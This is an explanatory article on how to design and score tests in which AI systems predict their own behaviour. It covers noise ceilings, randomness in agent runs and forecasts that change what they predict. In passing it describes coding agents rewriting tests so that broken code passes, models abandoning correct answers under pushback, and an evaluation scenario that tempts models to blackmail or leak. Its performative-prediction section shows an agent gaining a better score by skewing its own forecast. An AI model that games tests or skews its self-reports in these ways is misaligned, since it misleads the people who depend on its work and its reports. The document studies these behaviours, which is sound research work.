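# Designing self-prediction tests for AI systems and choosing how far ahead they should predict

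## What a self-prediction test consists of

In a self-prediction test, an AI system predicts its own later behaviour, and the tester scores the prediction against what the system then does. The prediction can cover anything from the next word of an answer to the outcome of a job that takes hours. Most systems tested so far are large language models (the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) or agents built on them.

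Suppose a software engineer is about to give a bug to a coding agent, a language model that can read files, change them and run programs. She first asks the agent whether it will finish, how many tokens (the units of text by which providers bill) it will use, and whether it will edit the test files. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) opens with almost the same scene, in which an engineer wants to know the odds of success before she delegates. The question about test files concerns the agent's conduct, because an agent that cannot repair a program can sometimes rewrite the tests so that the broken program passes. In *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for this kind of cheating, agents can edit the testing script and the test cases as freely as their own solution.

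### How the behaviour comes about

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark, and the model has a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands of them. At each step it computes a score $z_i$ for every token in the vocabulary, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

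A decoder then picks one token and appends it to the text, and the model computes new scores for the next token. $T$ is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice is. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives an example with four candidate tokens whose scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. At a temperature of 1, the top token has a probability of 0.637 and the second 0.202. The top token's probability rises to 0.869 at a temperature of 0.5 and falls to 0.453 at 2. Setting the temperature to 0 usually means that the decoder always takes the top-scoring token, so the same prompt under the same numerical conditions gives the same text. At higher temperatures, the decoder draws at random according to the probabilities, so the same prompt can give different answers.

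An agent runs a language model in a loop. The code around the model builds the prompt, passes the model's output to tools such as a file editor or a terminal, feeds the results back, and calls the model again until the job ends. Engineers call this code the harness. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a language model plus a harness. A run is one execution of a task from a fixed starting point.

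A different token may change only the wording of a single answer, but in a run it can change which file the agent opens first, and what the agent reads there affects every later step. Hydari and Iqbal point to other sources of chance besides sampling, including live databases, web pages and the way a provider's servers batch requests, which the user can't control by fixing the random seed. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models four times each on 500 coding problems from real software projects. On average, the most expensive of the four runs cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and in the most extreme case, one run used 30 times as many tokens as another on the same problem. The engineer's second question therefore has no single right answer when she asks it.

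### The parts of the test

The tester first has to fix the system, because if the forecast comes from one configuration and the behaviour from another, the test compares two systems. For an agent, this means fixing the harness as well as the model. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026), a benchmark of how well agents handle time, treats the model inside its harness as the agent, and its results support this. When told how long to work, GPT-6 Astra ended 61% of its runs within 5% of the requested time in OpenAI's Codex harness, and 27% in Anthropic's Claude Code. The tester also has to fix the model's settings. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) ran three frontier models with and without reasoning (written working before the answer) and found that switching it on changed the behaviour being predicted.

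The next part of the test is the question that asks for the prediction. For single answers, *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2025) uses a hypothetical. The model is told to suppose it had been given a certain prompt, then asked about some property of its answer, such as the second character. It isn't asked for the answer itself, because it could then ignore the hypothetical, respond to the prompt as usual and score perfectly. Agents present a similar problem, because an agent with access to its tools could do the task in order to predict how it would go. Bai and colleagues let their agents look around the code and run preliminary commands, but told them to return an estimate and not attempt a fix.

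The target is the quantity the forecast has to match, and it must be defined precisely enough that two people reading the log would agree on its value. "Will you finish?" might become "Will the program pass a set of tests that I have kept back?" For the token count, the engineer must decide whether to include input tokens. This choice matters a good deal because the harness sends the accumulated history back to the model at every step, and Bai and colleagues found that input drove the cost more than output did. The question about test files needs a rule for cases where the agent edits them and later restores them.

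The prediction horizon is the distance between the moment of the forecast and the behaviour forecast. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) has a formal version. Given the history $H_{\leq t}$ up to time $t$, a predictor states a probability distribution for an outcome $V$ at a later time,

$$\hat{p}(V_{t+h} \mid H_{\leq t}), \qquad h \geq 0,$$

and $h$ is the horizon. For the coding agent, the horizon of the first question stretches from the asking to the end of the run, and nobody knows beforehand how far off that is. With the token count, the target is itself a measure of the horizon's length. An edit to the test files could come at the fifth step or the sixtieth, or never. A tester can shorten the horizon by asking again along the way, as Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, did after every tool call, with up to 70 calls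 per task. The prediction horizon is unrelated to the "time horizon" that the evaluation group METR reports, which is a measure of ability: the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time.

Then the system acts, and the tester records what it does. Binder and colleagues sampled the behaviour at temperature 0 in a separate context, so that the forecast was not part of the text the model was responding to. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko keep their timer outside the agent's sealed environment, so the agent can neither see nor change it. One run yields one outcome, finished or not, so the tester has to repeat the run to learn how likely that outcome was. Binder and colleagues drew 20 samples per prompt at temperature 1 to estimate the distribution of a model's answers.

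How to score a forecast depends on its form. A single-word forecast can be scored by exact match. For a probability, a common choice is the Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. An agent that gives itself an 80% chance of finishing a task scores 0.04 if it finishes and 0.64 if it fails. For rates and token counts, researchers often report the Pearson correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely forecasts and outcomes rise and fall together. Correlation does not measure whether forecasts are too high or too low overall. An agent that forecast exactly half its true token use on every job would have a correlation of 1 but overrun every budget based on its forecasts, so Blandfort and Pawar also report the average size of the error and its direction.

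Finally, the score needs a baseline, a simple forecast to compare it with. Suppose the coding agent finishes 70% of jobs of this kind. The base-rate baseline forecasts 70% every time, without using any information about the particular job, and its average Brier score is $0.7 \times 0.3^2 + 0.3 \times 0.7^2 = 0.21$. If the agent's own forecasts average 0.168, their error is a fifth lower, so the skill score is $1 - 0.168/0.21 = 0.2$. When a quantity drifts over time, the persistence baseline, which forecasts that it will stay as it is now, is often harder to beat. For questions with a few possible answers, Binder and colleagues use the most common answer as the baseline. If a model completes number sequences with an even number 80% of the time, always predicting "even" is right 80% of the time, and they count a self-prediction that does no better as a failure.

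### Kinds of target

Researchers have used targets ranging from one word to a working day, and each target has a natural unit for measuring the horizon.

| Target | Example of a question | Natural unit of horizon |
|---|---|---|
| A word of the next answer | What will your second word be? | Words or tokens |
| A property of the next answer | Would your answer be an even number? | Tokens, up to the point that settles the property |
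| A rate over many situations | How often would you edit the test files? | Tasks |
| Success | Will you finish? | Steps left in the run |
| Cost | How many tokens will you use? | Tokens |
| Runtime | How long will this take you? | Seconds or minutes |
| An internal state | What will your hidden state be? | Time steps of the network |

The first row has the shortest horizons. In *Me, Myself, and π* (2026), the model has to name the first, second or third word of the answer it would give to a question. Questions about runtime can be almost as simple. The prompt in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (2026) gives a task and requests an estimate in seconds, with no other text.

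A rate, unlike a single event, does not come true at any one moment. Blandfort and Pawar measure behaviour in conditions, which are groups of similar items. In one of their evaluations, each condition is an academic subject, and the rate is how often the model abandons a correct answer when the user pushes back. The engineer's third question can be about an event or a rate. She can ask whether the agent will edit the tests on this job, or on how many of the next hundred jobs it will do so.

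Internal states are the least familiar target because users never see them. The small agent in *Self-Monitoring Benefits from Structural Integration* (2026) is a recurrent network, which carries a set of numbers (its hidden state) from each time step to the next. Part of the network predicts all 96 of those numbers five steps ahead, and the training program later compares the prediction with the actual values. Researchers have mostly asked large language models about their present state, which is a horizon of zero. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) planted the pattern for a known concept in a model's internal activity and asked the model whether it noticed anything. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. This experiment tests self-report rather than prediction, but it also gives the experimenter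 a known right answer to check against.

### Where the tests came from and what people want from them

Self-prediction tests grew out of research on whether language models know what they know. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) had models answer a question and then estimate the probability that the answer was true. They also trained models to estimate, before answering, the probability that they could answer correctly, and compared this estimate with the fraction of sampled answers that were correct. This second task is a self-prediction test with success as its target. In 2024, Rudolf Laine and colleagues released the Situational Awareness Dataset, which tests what models know about their own identity, abilities and circumstances, and whether they can predict their own behaviour. Also in 2024, Binder and colleagues further trained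 (finetuned) models on examples of their own behaviour and found that each model then predicted itself better than a different model trained on the same examples did. Since late 2025, the targets have also included the success, cost and runtime of whole agent runs.

Blandfort and Pawar want such forecasts because developers can test a model in only a small fraction of the situations it will meet, and long jobs with tools and several parties are expensive to stage. If a model could reliably report what it would do, its reports could cover some of the untested situations. Forecasts could also help with budgeting. Bai and colleagues observe that users of coding agents commit to paying for a run before they know what it will cost. Even a rough forecast would let a provider ask for approval before an expensive run. Barkan and colleagues are interested in knowing when not to act, an ability that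 could also aid misuse. An agent carrying out a cyberattack risks detection with each failed action, so one that foresees its failures is more dangerous. Others want evidence of self-knowledge for its own sake, particularly of privileged access, meaning information a system has about itself that an outside observer with the same evidence lacks.

These purposes call for different tests. The engineer with a budget can get her forecast from the agent, another model or a spreadsheet of past jobs, as long as it is accurate. But a researcher studying self-knowledge learns almost nothing from a forecast that the spreadsheet could match.

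A badly designed self-prediction test can give a misleading score. If an agent uses twice as many tokens the second time it runs the same job, no single forecast can be exact for both runs, so some of the error is not the agent's fault. Timing can also distort the score. If an engineer waits until the last step to ask the agent whether the job will succeed, the answer may already be visible, but if she asks before the first step, it may depend on hours of results that don't exist yet. Before she interprets the score, she needs to know whether any predictor could have got the answer right and whether the test asks the agent to predict a suitable distance ahead, given how quickly the system changes.

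## Random behaviour and the best score a perfect predictor could reach

Suppose a model answers a question with A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time. A predictor that knew these odds exactly would do best by predicting A every time, but it would still be wrong 40% of the time because it couldn't know which answer the next sample would give. If it imitated the model by predicting A at random 60% of the time and B otherwise, it would be right only 52% of the time, compared with 60% for always predicting A.

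A probability forecast has a similar limit. If the model gives answer A with probability $p$ and the predictor forecasts $q$, the expected Brier score is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p).$$

The first term is zero when the forecast equals $p$. The second does not depend on the forecast, and at $p = 0.6$ it is 0.24. Always forecasting 50% would score 0.25, so knowing $p$ exactly improves the score on this question by only 0.01.

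A predictor has more room to show skill when tasks differ a lot in their chances of success. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) ran agents 64 times per question on GAIA, a set of questions that require reasoning, calculation or tools. They calculated what share of the variance in each agent's results came from differences between questions rather than between runs of the same question. On the hardest questions, the share was 0.30 for an agent built on GPT-4o and 0.63 for one built on GPT-5. When each result is simply right or wrong, this share is also the highest skill score a predictor could reach against the base-rate baseline, because the baseline's error equals the total variance and a perfect predictor's error equals the variance between runs. A predictor that knew the GPT-4o agent's exact chance of success on each of the hardest questions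 would therefore remove only 30% of the baseline's error.

### Four ways to state the target

The tester can often raise the limit by asking for a different prediction. The table shows the best expected score for predicting the model that gives answer A with probability 0.6.

| Target | Best expected result |
|---|---|
| One sample | Right 60% of the time |
| The most likely output | Right every time, if the tester has identified it correctly |
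| The probability of A | Squared error of 0.24 against one sample, or 0.012 against the frequency in 20 samples |
| A rate over a condition | Squared error that shrinks in proportion to the number of samples in the condition |

A user often cares about a single sample, since an engineer delegates a particular job rather than an average one. The most likely output is a fairer target for a predictor, but it doesn't distinguish a model that outputs A 51% of the time from one that outputs A 99% of the time. The tester also has to estimate it from samples, and with eleven samples of a 60/40 choice, the less likely option gets the majority about a quarter of the time. Decoding at temperature 0 doesn't always give the answer that is most common under sampling, because it takes the top token at every step. A tester who measures behaviour at temperature 0 should therefore ask for a prediction of behaviour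 at that temperature.

Predicting a probability preserves information that is lost when only the most likely output is predicted, but it requires repeated runs. Predicting a rate over a whole condition requires fewer runs per item because the rate pools many items. *AgentLens* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, ran one configuration five times. The overall quality index varied little, with a standard deviation of 0.94 on a 100-point scale. But of the 32 combinations of scenario and user tested, 15 passed every time, one failed every time and 16 passed in some runs and failed in others. A predictor could therefore have forecast the index almost exactly, but for half of the combinations it could not have been certain of the result of a single run.

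However, a pooled rate doesn't show how much the model's behaviour varies on each question. A model that caves to pushback on half of twenty questions might cave on the same ten every time and never on the others. Its rate on those twenty would then be exactly 50% on every rerun. But if the forecast is about questions of that kind in general, the rate also depends on which twenty the tester happened to choose, and a different twenty could easily have given 40% or 60%. The tester has to decide whether the forecast is about those twenty questions or about that kind of question in general.

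### Where the randomness comes from

Sampling is the most obvious source of random behaviour. Setting the temperature to 0 should remove it, but in practice some variation remains. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Thinking Machines Lab gave a large Qwen3 model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts.

The cause is a combination of rounding and server traffic. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. For example, $(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20}$ gives 0, while $0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20})$ gives 0.1. A server handles many users' requests together in a batch, and the batch size affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. One user's result therefore depends slightly on how busy the server is. The difference is usually too small to matter, but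 it can change which token ranks first when the top two scores are close, as *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) notes. When Thinking Machines Lab switched to code that adds in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical. This code is slower. In a separate test on a smaller model, generation took 42 seconds, compared with 26 for the standard code.

How much randomness lowers the best possible score depends on the target. The 1,000 Feynman texts were identical for their first 102 tokens. At the next token they split, with 992 giving his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The most common complete text appeared only 78 times. A perfect predictor could have predicted the second word every time and the wording of the birthplace 99% of the time, but the whole text less than 8% of the time.

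One changed token can decide whether an agent completes its task. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs on 500 coding tasks, using three open models in two harnesses and repeating every configuration ten times. The share of tasks solved differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between the best and worst of ten identical repetitions, and temperature 0 did not reduce the spread. In one pair of runs at temperature 0, the agent wrote the same 93 tokens and then continued with "Let me search" in one run and "Let me check" in the other. The first run went straight to one file and put its patch in the wrong place, while the second searched the whole directory and solved the task.

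Results on individual tasks are less certain than the overall scores suggest. One of the models, DeepSWE-preview, solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt. Given five attempts, it solved 15.5% of tasks every time and 52.9% at least once, so its result varied between attempts on about 37% of tasks.

Newer models differ in how much their scores vary between runs. In *EvoWeb* (2026), which tests coding agents on web applications that keep changing, the standard deviation of the grade over three repetitions was 0.004 for Claude Fable 5 and about 0.025 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8, roughly half the gap between the benchmark's tiers of models. The benchmark matters at least as much as the model. In *AgentSWE* (2026), repeated evaluations of one unchanged agent had standard deviations ranging from 4.5 points on one benchmark to 20.8 on another. Testers therefore can't reuse a noise estimate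 from a different model or set of tasks.

Some of the variation in an agent's results comes from the machines it runs on. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes runs of one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, under six limits on computing resources. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no limits than with the strictest ones. On one statistics task, some models begin by installing a large set of software packages. This works with plenty of memory, but under a tight limit the container runs out of memory before the agent has written any code. An agent could therefore predict all its own actions correctly and still be wrong to predict success, because it misjudged the available memory. Anthropic also noticed that pass rates changed with the time of day, probably because of traffic on its servers, although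 it did not formally measure the effect.

Graders are another source of randomness. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re (2026) audited the same benchmark and found defects in 28 of its 89 tasks, including checks that were too loosely specified and software that had changed since release. Repairing the defects raised some agents' scores by up to 12 points. A grader that makes the same mistake every time adds no randomness, but the agent then has to predict that mistake as well as its own behaviour. The risk is smaller when the target is an action that a program can detect. In four of the nine evaluations that Blandfort and Pawar use, the scored event is an action by the model, such as calling a forbidden tool.

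Finally, the model itself can change. A provider may update a model without changing its name, and *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) notes that even an open model can perform differently from one provider to another. If a tester collects forecasts in June and behaviour in August, an update in July looks like a failure of self-knowledge. Testers can reduce this risk by alternating between collecting forecasts and behaviour, and by rerunning a few fixed prompts at the start and end to check for changes in the model.

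### The noise ceiling on a correlation

When the targets are rates, the usual score is a correlation, and noise limits that too. Neuroscientists met this problem earlier, because they test computer models by how well they predict brain recordings, and a brain never responds to the same picture or sound exactly the same way twice. They use the term "noise ceiling" for the best score that the noise allows. *Methods for computing the maximum performance of computational models of fMRI responses* (Lage-Castellanos, Valente and colleagues, 2019) derives it for brain scans, and the same steps work for a language model's behaviour.

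Let $\theta_i$ be the true rate of a behaviour in condition $i$. The tester measures $y_i = \theta_i + e_i$, where the sampling error $e_i$ is unrelated to the true rate. A perfect predictor forecasts $\theta_i$. Since the error is unrelated to the forecast, the covariance between forecasts and measurements is just the variance of the true rates, $\sigma_\theta^2$. Dividing it by the two standard deviations gives the correlation:

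$$r_{\max} = \frac{\sigma_\theta^2}{\sigma_\theta\sqrt{\sigma_\theta^2 + \sigma_e^2}} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_\theta^2}{\sigma_\theta^2 + \sigma_e^2}}$$

If every condition has $n$ independent yes-or-no samples and the rates have a mean of $\mu$, the average sampling variance is

$$\sigma_e^2 = \frac{\mu(1-\mu) - \sigma_\theta^2}{n}.$$

If a behaviour has a mean rate of 0.3 and a true standard deviation of 0.1 across conditions, the average variance of a single sample within a condition is $0.21 - 0.01 = 0.20$. With 10 samples per condition, the sampling variance of the measured rate is 0.02, and the ceiling on a perfect predictor's score is $\sqrt{0.01/0.03}$, or about 0.58. The ceiling rises to $\sqrt{0.01/0.014}$, about 0.85, with 50 samples and to 0.95 with 200. It falls when the true rates vary less across conditions. With a true standard deviation of 0.05, 50 samples would give a ceiling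 of only 0.61.

The fraction under the square root is the reliability, the expected correlation between two independent measurements of the same rates. A tester who doesn't know the true rates can therefore measure everything twice, correlate the two sets and take the square root to estimate the highest possible correlation. *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (Maier, Gruaz and colleagues, 2026) cites work by van Bree and colleagues (2025) showing that researchers often use the reliability itself as this ceiling, without taking the square root. In the example with 10 samples, the reliability is 0.33. A predictor with a correlation of 0.3 has reached about half of the true ceiling, but dividing by 0.33 would put it at about 90%.

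The error term must also include all variation that was unpredictable when the forecast was made. Lage-Castellanos and colleagues found that leaving out differences between scanning runs made the ceiling too high. A tester who takes all fifty samples in one afternoon could also overestimate the ceiling, because the samples share the same server conditions and model version. Anthropic recommends spreading runs across different times of day and several days.

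### Estimating the ceiling from one set of measurements

Measuring everything twice is expensive, so Blandfort and Pawar simulate the second measurement. They work with one model on one evaluation at a time, a combination they call a cell. In the sycophancy test, for instance, a cell holds a model's rate of caving to pushback in each of 23 academic subjects. The method is called a parametric bootstrap:

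1. Treat each condition's measured rate as the true one, and simulate a new set of yes-or-no samples at that rate. Do this twice, to get a pair of simulated measurements.
2. Correlate the two members of the pair across the conditions.
3. Repeat with 300 pairs, average the correlations to get the reliability, and take its square root.

They then drop any cell with a reliability below 0.5 (a ceiling below 0.71), constant rates, or fewer than three usable conditions. The rules depend only on the measured behaviour, so nobody can use them to remove a cell because a favoured method did badly in it. An earlier version of the first rule used the lower end of the ceiling's confidence interval, but it dropped cells with high ceilings merely because they had few conditions.

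The reliability rule excluded six cells from the final test data, five of them in DiscrimEval, which measures demographic bias. The target there is the rate at which the model favours one group of applicants minus the rate at which it favours a reference group. This difference includes the sampling error of both rates, and with 50 samples for each, the error was about as large as the real differences between conditions.

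The bootstrap overestimates the ceiling when samples are few. Measured rates are more spread out than true rates because they contain noise, and the simulation treats the extra spread as real. In the example with 10 samples, the measured rates have a variance of 0.03, of which 0.02 is noise. If each simulated measurement also has 10 samples per condition, the method gives a reliability of about 0.63 and a ceiling of 0.79, when the correct values are 0.33 and 0.58. The cell would pass a cutoff that it should fail. With 50 samples the error is small, with a ceiling of 0.88 instead of 0.85. Most of the evaluations have at least 20 samples per condition, but $\tau^2$-bench, a simulated airline help desk, has only eight episodes per task, so its ceilings are probably too high.

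### Floor effects

If a model never misbehaves in any condition, its misbehaviour rate has zero variance and the correlation is undefined. Blandfort and Pawar dropped nine cells for this reason. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, with and without reasoning, took no harmful action in any of 24 versions of a scenario that gives the model an incentive to blackmail someone, leak secrets or let a person die.

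With 20 samples per version, a clean record is weak evidence about any one version, because a model with a true rate of 5% would still produce 20 clean samples 36% of the time. But a clean record over all 480 samples means the average rate across versions is very probably below about 0.6%.

In such a cell, a model that forecasts 0% for itself has an average error of zero. Anybody who assumes that AI models behave well would also have zero error, so the cell can't reveal self-knowledge. Leaving it out is reasonable, but then the safest models drop out of part of the comparison. Blandfort and Pawar compare frontier models with smaller ones on only four text-based evaluations, because some frontier models hardly vary on the agentic ones.

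When a target behaviour does not vary, the same recordings sometimes contain another that does. With reasoning on, DeepSeek V4 Pro made no forbidden change to a booking in any of the seven $\tau^2$-bench test conditions, so the conditions could not be ranked by violation rate. The rate at which it transferred customers to a human did vary, so that cell was kept with the transfer rate as its target.

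### Whether dividing by the ceiling flatters weak predictors

Blandfort and Pawar report each method's average correlation and its median ratio of correlation to ceiling. One possible objection is that dividing by the ceiling makes poor forecasts look better than they are, since a correlation of 0.3 becomes 0.52 when the ceiling is 0.58.

If the ceiling is accurate, the ratio estimates the correlation between the forecasts and the true rates, which the tester can only measure with noise. If that correlation is 0.5, the tester will see about 0.29 with 10 samples per condition and 0.42 with 50, and might conclude from the raw numbers that the model predicts its own behaviour better in the second evaluation, when only the number of samples differs. A correlation near zero stays near zero after it is divided by the ceiling. When Blandfort and Pawar gave models only a description of the situation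 and asked about their own behaviour, the average correlation was 0.04 and the median ratio was 0.00.

The objection is stronger when the ceiling is low or uncertain. Dividing a correlation by 0.58 multiplies both the correlation and its chance error by 1.7. Psychologists have long seen this problem with a related correction, published by Charles Spearman in 1904, which allows for noise in both of the quantities being correlated. In a simulation in *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize correlations* (2023), the true correlation was 0.80 and the corrected values ran from 0.38 to 1.72, although no real correlation can exceed 1. Moss (2026) shows in *Inference for Disattenuated Correlations* that the usual confidence intervals leave out some of the uncertainty because they treat the reliability as exactly known. In one of his examples, the lower end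 of the interval falls from 0.95 to 0.84 once he allows for uncertainty in the reliabilities. The estimated ceiling can also be too low, which pushes the ratio up. Maier and colleagues found that the common estimators for brain data underestimate the ceiling in various settings.

Blandfort and Pawar limit the damage by keeping only cells with a ceiling of at least 0.71, so the division can raise a correlation by at most 41%. A better safeguard is to report both the raw correlation and the ratio, along with the ceiling and the number of samples used to estimate it. The raw correlation is closer to what an engineer acting on the forecasts will experience, because the outcomes she faces are noisy. A researcher studying how well a model can predict its own tendencies also needs the ratio. When models were given the exact test questions and predicted their own rates, the average correlation was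 0.24 and the median ratio was 0.27. Even if some of the ceilings are too high, noise in the measured rates explains only a small part of the gap between these scores and a perfect 1.

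## When making the forecast changes the behaviour

A noise ceiling is based on the assumption that the forecast doesn't affect how likely the behaviour is. That assumption fails if the agent sees the forecast and reacts to it. Suppose the engineer's coding agent has an instruction to do the opposite of any forecast it reads. It leaves the test files alone if she tells it that it will edit them, and edits them if she tells it that it won't. Every definite forecast she shows it is therefore false, even though she knows how it will react to each one.

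She has more options if she can forecast a probability. Let $R(p)$ be the chance that the agent edits the files after reading the forecast $p$. The forecast is correct if

$$p = R(p),$$

and a value of $p$ for which this holds is a fixed point of $R$. Take a milder agent that edits the files in 80% of runs after reading a forecast of 0% and in 30% after reading a forecast of 100%, with a straight line in between. Then $R(p) = 0.8 - 0.5p$, and solving $p = 0.8 - 0.5p$ gives $p = 0.8/1.5$, or about 0.53. If the engineer tells this agent that it has a 53% chance of editing the files, it does so in 53% of runs.

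### Whether a correct forecast exists

If $R$ is continuous, meaning that a small change in the forecast never makes the rate jump, there is at least one fixed point. Because the rate lies between 0 and 1, the difference $R(p) - p$ is at least zero at $p = 0$ and at most zero at $p = 1$, so it must equal zero for some $p$ from 0 to 1. When there are more than two outcomes, the forecast is a list of probabilities, and Brouwer's fixed-point theorem gives the same guarantee.

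If an agent's behaviour changes when the forecast crosses a threshold, there may be no correct forecast. Suppose the agent edits the files in 80% of runs if the forecast is below 50%, and in 20% of runs otherwise. A correct forecast would have to be 80% or 20%, but forecasting 80% lowers the rate to 20%, and forecasting 20% raises it to 80%.

Thresholds matter when testers run a language model at temperature 0. With everything else held fixed, the agent then either edits the files after reading a given forecast or it doesn't, so $R(p)$ is always 0 or 1. The only possible fixed points are 0% and 100%, and a contrary agent has neither. Sampling at a higher temperature can smooth the response. Rounding forecasts to whole percentages is a lesser problem. The milder agent's exact fixed point is 53.33…%, but a forecast of 53% produces a rate of 53.5%.

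An engineer who doesn't know $R$ can look for the fixed point by repeated correction. She shows the agent a forecast, measures the rate, and uses that rate as the next forecast. With the milder agent, starting from 0, the next forecasts are 0.8, 0.4, 0.6, 0.5, and 0.55. Each correction overshoots, but the distance to the fixed point, about 0.53, halves every time because the slope of $R$ is −0.5. If $R(p) = 1 - p$, the fixed point is 0.5, but the corrections starting from 0 alternate between 1 and 0 forever. If she instead moves only halfway to the measured rate each time, she reaches 0.5 on the second forecast.

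### Published forecasts and predicted choices

Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, traces the problem of forecasts that change what they predict to Oskar Morgenstern. Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because publishing them can make them false. If a forecaster publishes a corrected forecast that allows for the public's reaction, the public reacts to that one too, and so on without end. Grunberg and Modigliani, in *Reflexive Prediction*, identify this regress as the original reason for doubting that correct public prediction is possible.

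Two papers from 1954, one by Herbert Simon on election forecasts and *The Predictability of Social Events* by Grunberg and Modigliani, used fixed-point theorems to prove that a correct public forecast can exist even when people react to it. The milder agent shows how this is possible, because the corrections to its forecast never end but converge on a forecast that needs no correction.

Grunberg and Jordan differ on how often such a forecast exists. Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, argued that most self-defeating cases have at least one correct prediction. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, modelled an economy under uncertainty and found that a statistically correct prediction may not exist unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data, even when the economy is otherwise well behaved.

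Philosophers were having a related argument about whether anyone can predict a person's choices. Karl Popper called a prediction's influence on the predicted event the "Oedipus effect". In *On the Logical Indeterminacy of a Free Choice* (1960), the brain researcher Donald MacKay imagined an observer who could work out a man's next choice from the state of his brain. The observer could be right as long as he didn't tell the man. But the man would not be bound to accept the prediction, because believing it would change the brain state on which it was based. MacKay was considering definite predictions. A fixed point is a partial reply to his argument, because the engineer's agent could believe a forecast of 53% and be right.

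Michael Scriven's *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (1965) describes a person who wants to defy prediction and has the same information and computing power as the predictor. Scriven argued that keeping the forecast secret doesn't help, because this person can work it out and do the opposite. David Lewis and Jane Richardson replied in 1966 that Scriven had assumed both parties have time to finish their calculations. Each has to calculate what the other will calculate, so they can't both finish before the choice is made.

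Randomising the forecast also works, even for threshold rules. Perdomo proves that a forecaster who may randomise can always find forecasts that are calibrated, meaning that they match outcomes on average, however abruptly people respond. He also shows that such forecasts can be useless. Suppose an agent always edits the files after a forecast below 50% and never does otherwise. If the engineer shows it 49% half the time and 51% the other half, her average forecast of 50% matches how often the agent edits the files. Anyone who knows the agent's rule and which number she showed can predict what it will do, but both forecasts are so close to 50% that they give almost none of that information. Perdomo constructs a case in which perfectly calibrated forecasts explain none of the variance in outcomes.

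### Forecasts that make themselves true

A forecast can also move behaviour towards what it predicts. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, describe a newspaper's AI that forecasts a bank run. The higher the forecast, the more readers withdraw their money. In their example, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all fixed points, meaning that publishing any one of them makes a run exactly that likely. If the newspaper keeps correcting its forecast, it ends up at 10% when it starts a little below 60%, and at 90% when it starts a little above. Either forecast would look excellent in a test of accuracy, although the forecast itself determined which of the two came true.

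Machine learning researchers call a prediction "performative" when it influences its own target. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) give the example of a bank that thinks an applicant is likely to default, charges a high interest rate, and thereby makes default more likely. They distinguish two goals, stability and optimality, which usually lead to different predictors. A performatively stable predictor is the best available for the data that its own use produces, so retraining on those data would leave it unchanged. A performatively optimal predictor has the lowest error when each candidate is judged on the data that its own use would produce.

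The difference matters for any system that earns a reward for accurate self-prediction. Suppose that reading a forecast makes the agent more likely to act on it, with $R(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p$. The only fixed point is 0.6. In the previous section, the forecaster had no control over the part of the expected Brier score that is due to chance, $R(1-R)$. Here the forecast can reduce it by making the behaviour more certain. The expected score works out as

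$$(p - R)^2 + R(1-R) = 0.3 - 0.1p,$$

which is lowest at $p = 1$. The honest forecast of 60% scores 0.24. A forecast of 100% raises the rate to 80% and scores 0.20. The agent gets a better score from a forecast that is 20 points off than from one that is exactly right.

The Brier score and similar rules reward honesty when forecasts can't affect outcomes. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that when forecasts can affect outcomes, the one with the best expected score is almost never a fixed point, meaning a forecast that matches the true probabilities once it has been made. In 948 simulated cases with five possible outcomes, the best-scoring forecast was an average straight-line distance of 0.10 from the true probabilities. A specially designed rule can make this error as small as the tester likes for yes-or-no questions, but no rule can do so for questions with three or more outcomes. The yes-or-no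 rule also has to punish errors far more heavily at some probabilities than at others.

The proof assumes that the forecaster knows how its forecast affects the outcome and aims for the best score. A model that has never been rewarded for self-prediction has no incentive to aim for that score, but its behaviour may still match a forecast for other reasons. For example, an agent may sleep to fill the working time a user requested.

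A system can also improve its score by becoming simpler. Premakumar, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems*, trained small networks to classify handwritten digits, photographs or film reviews and, at the same time, to output the values of some of their own hidden units. The training minimised a weighted sum of two errors,

$$\mathcal{L} = w_c L_c + w_s L_s,$$

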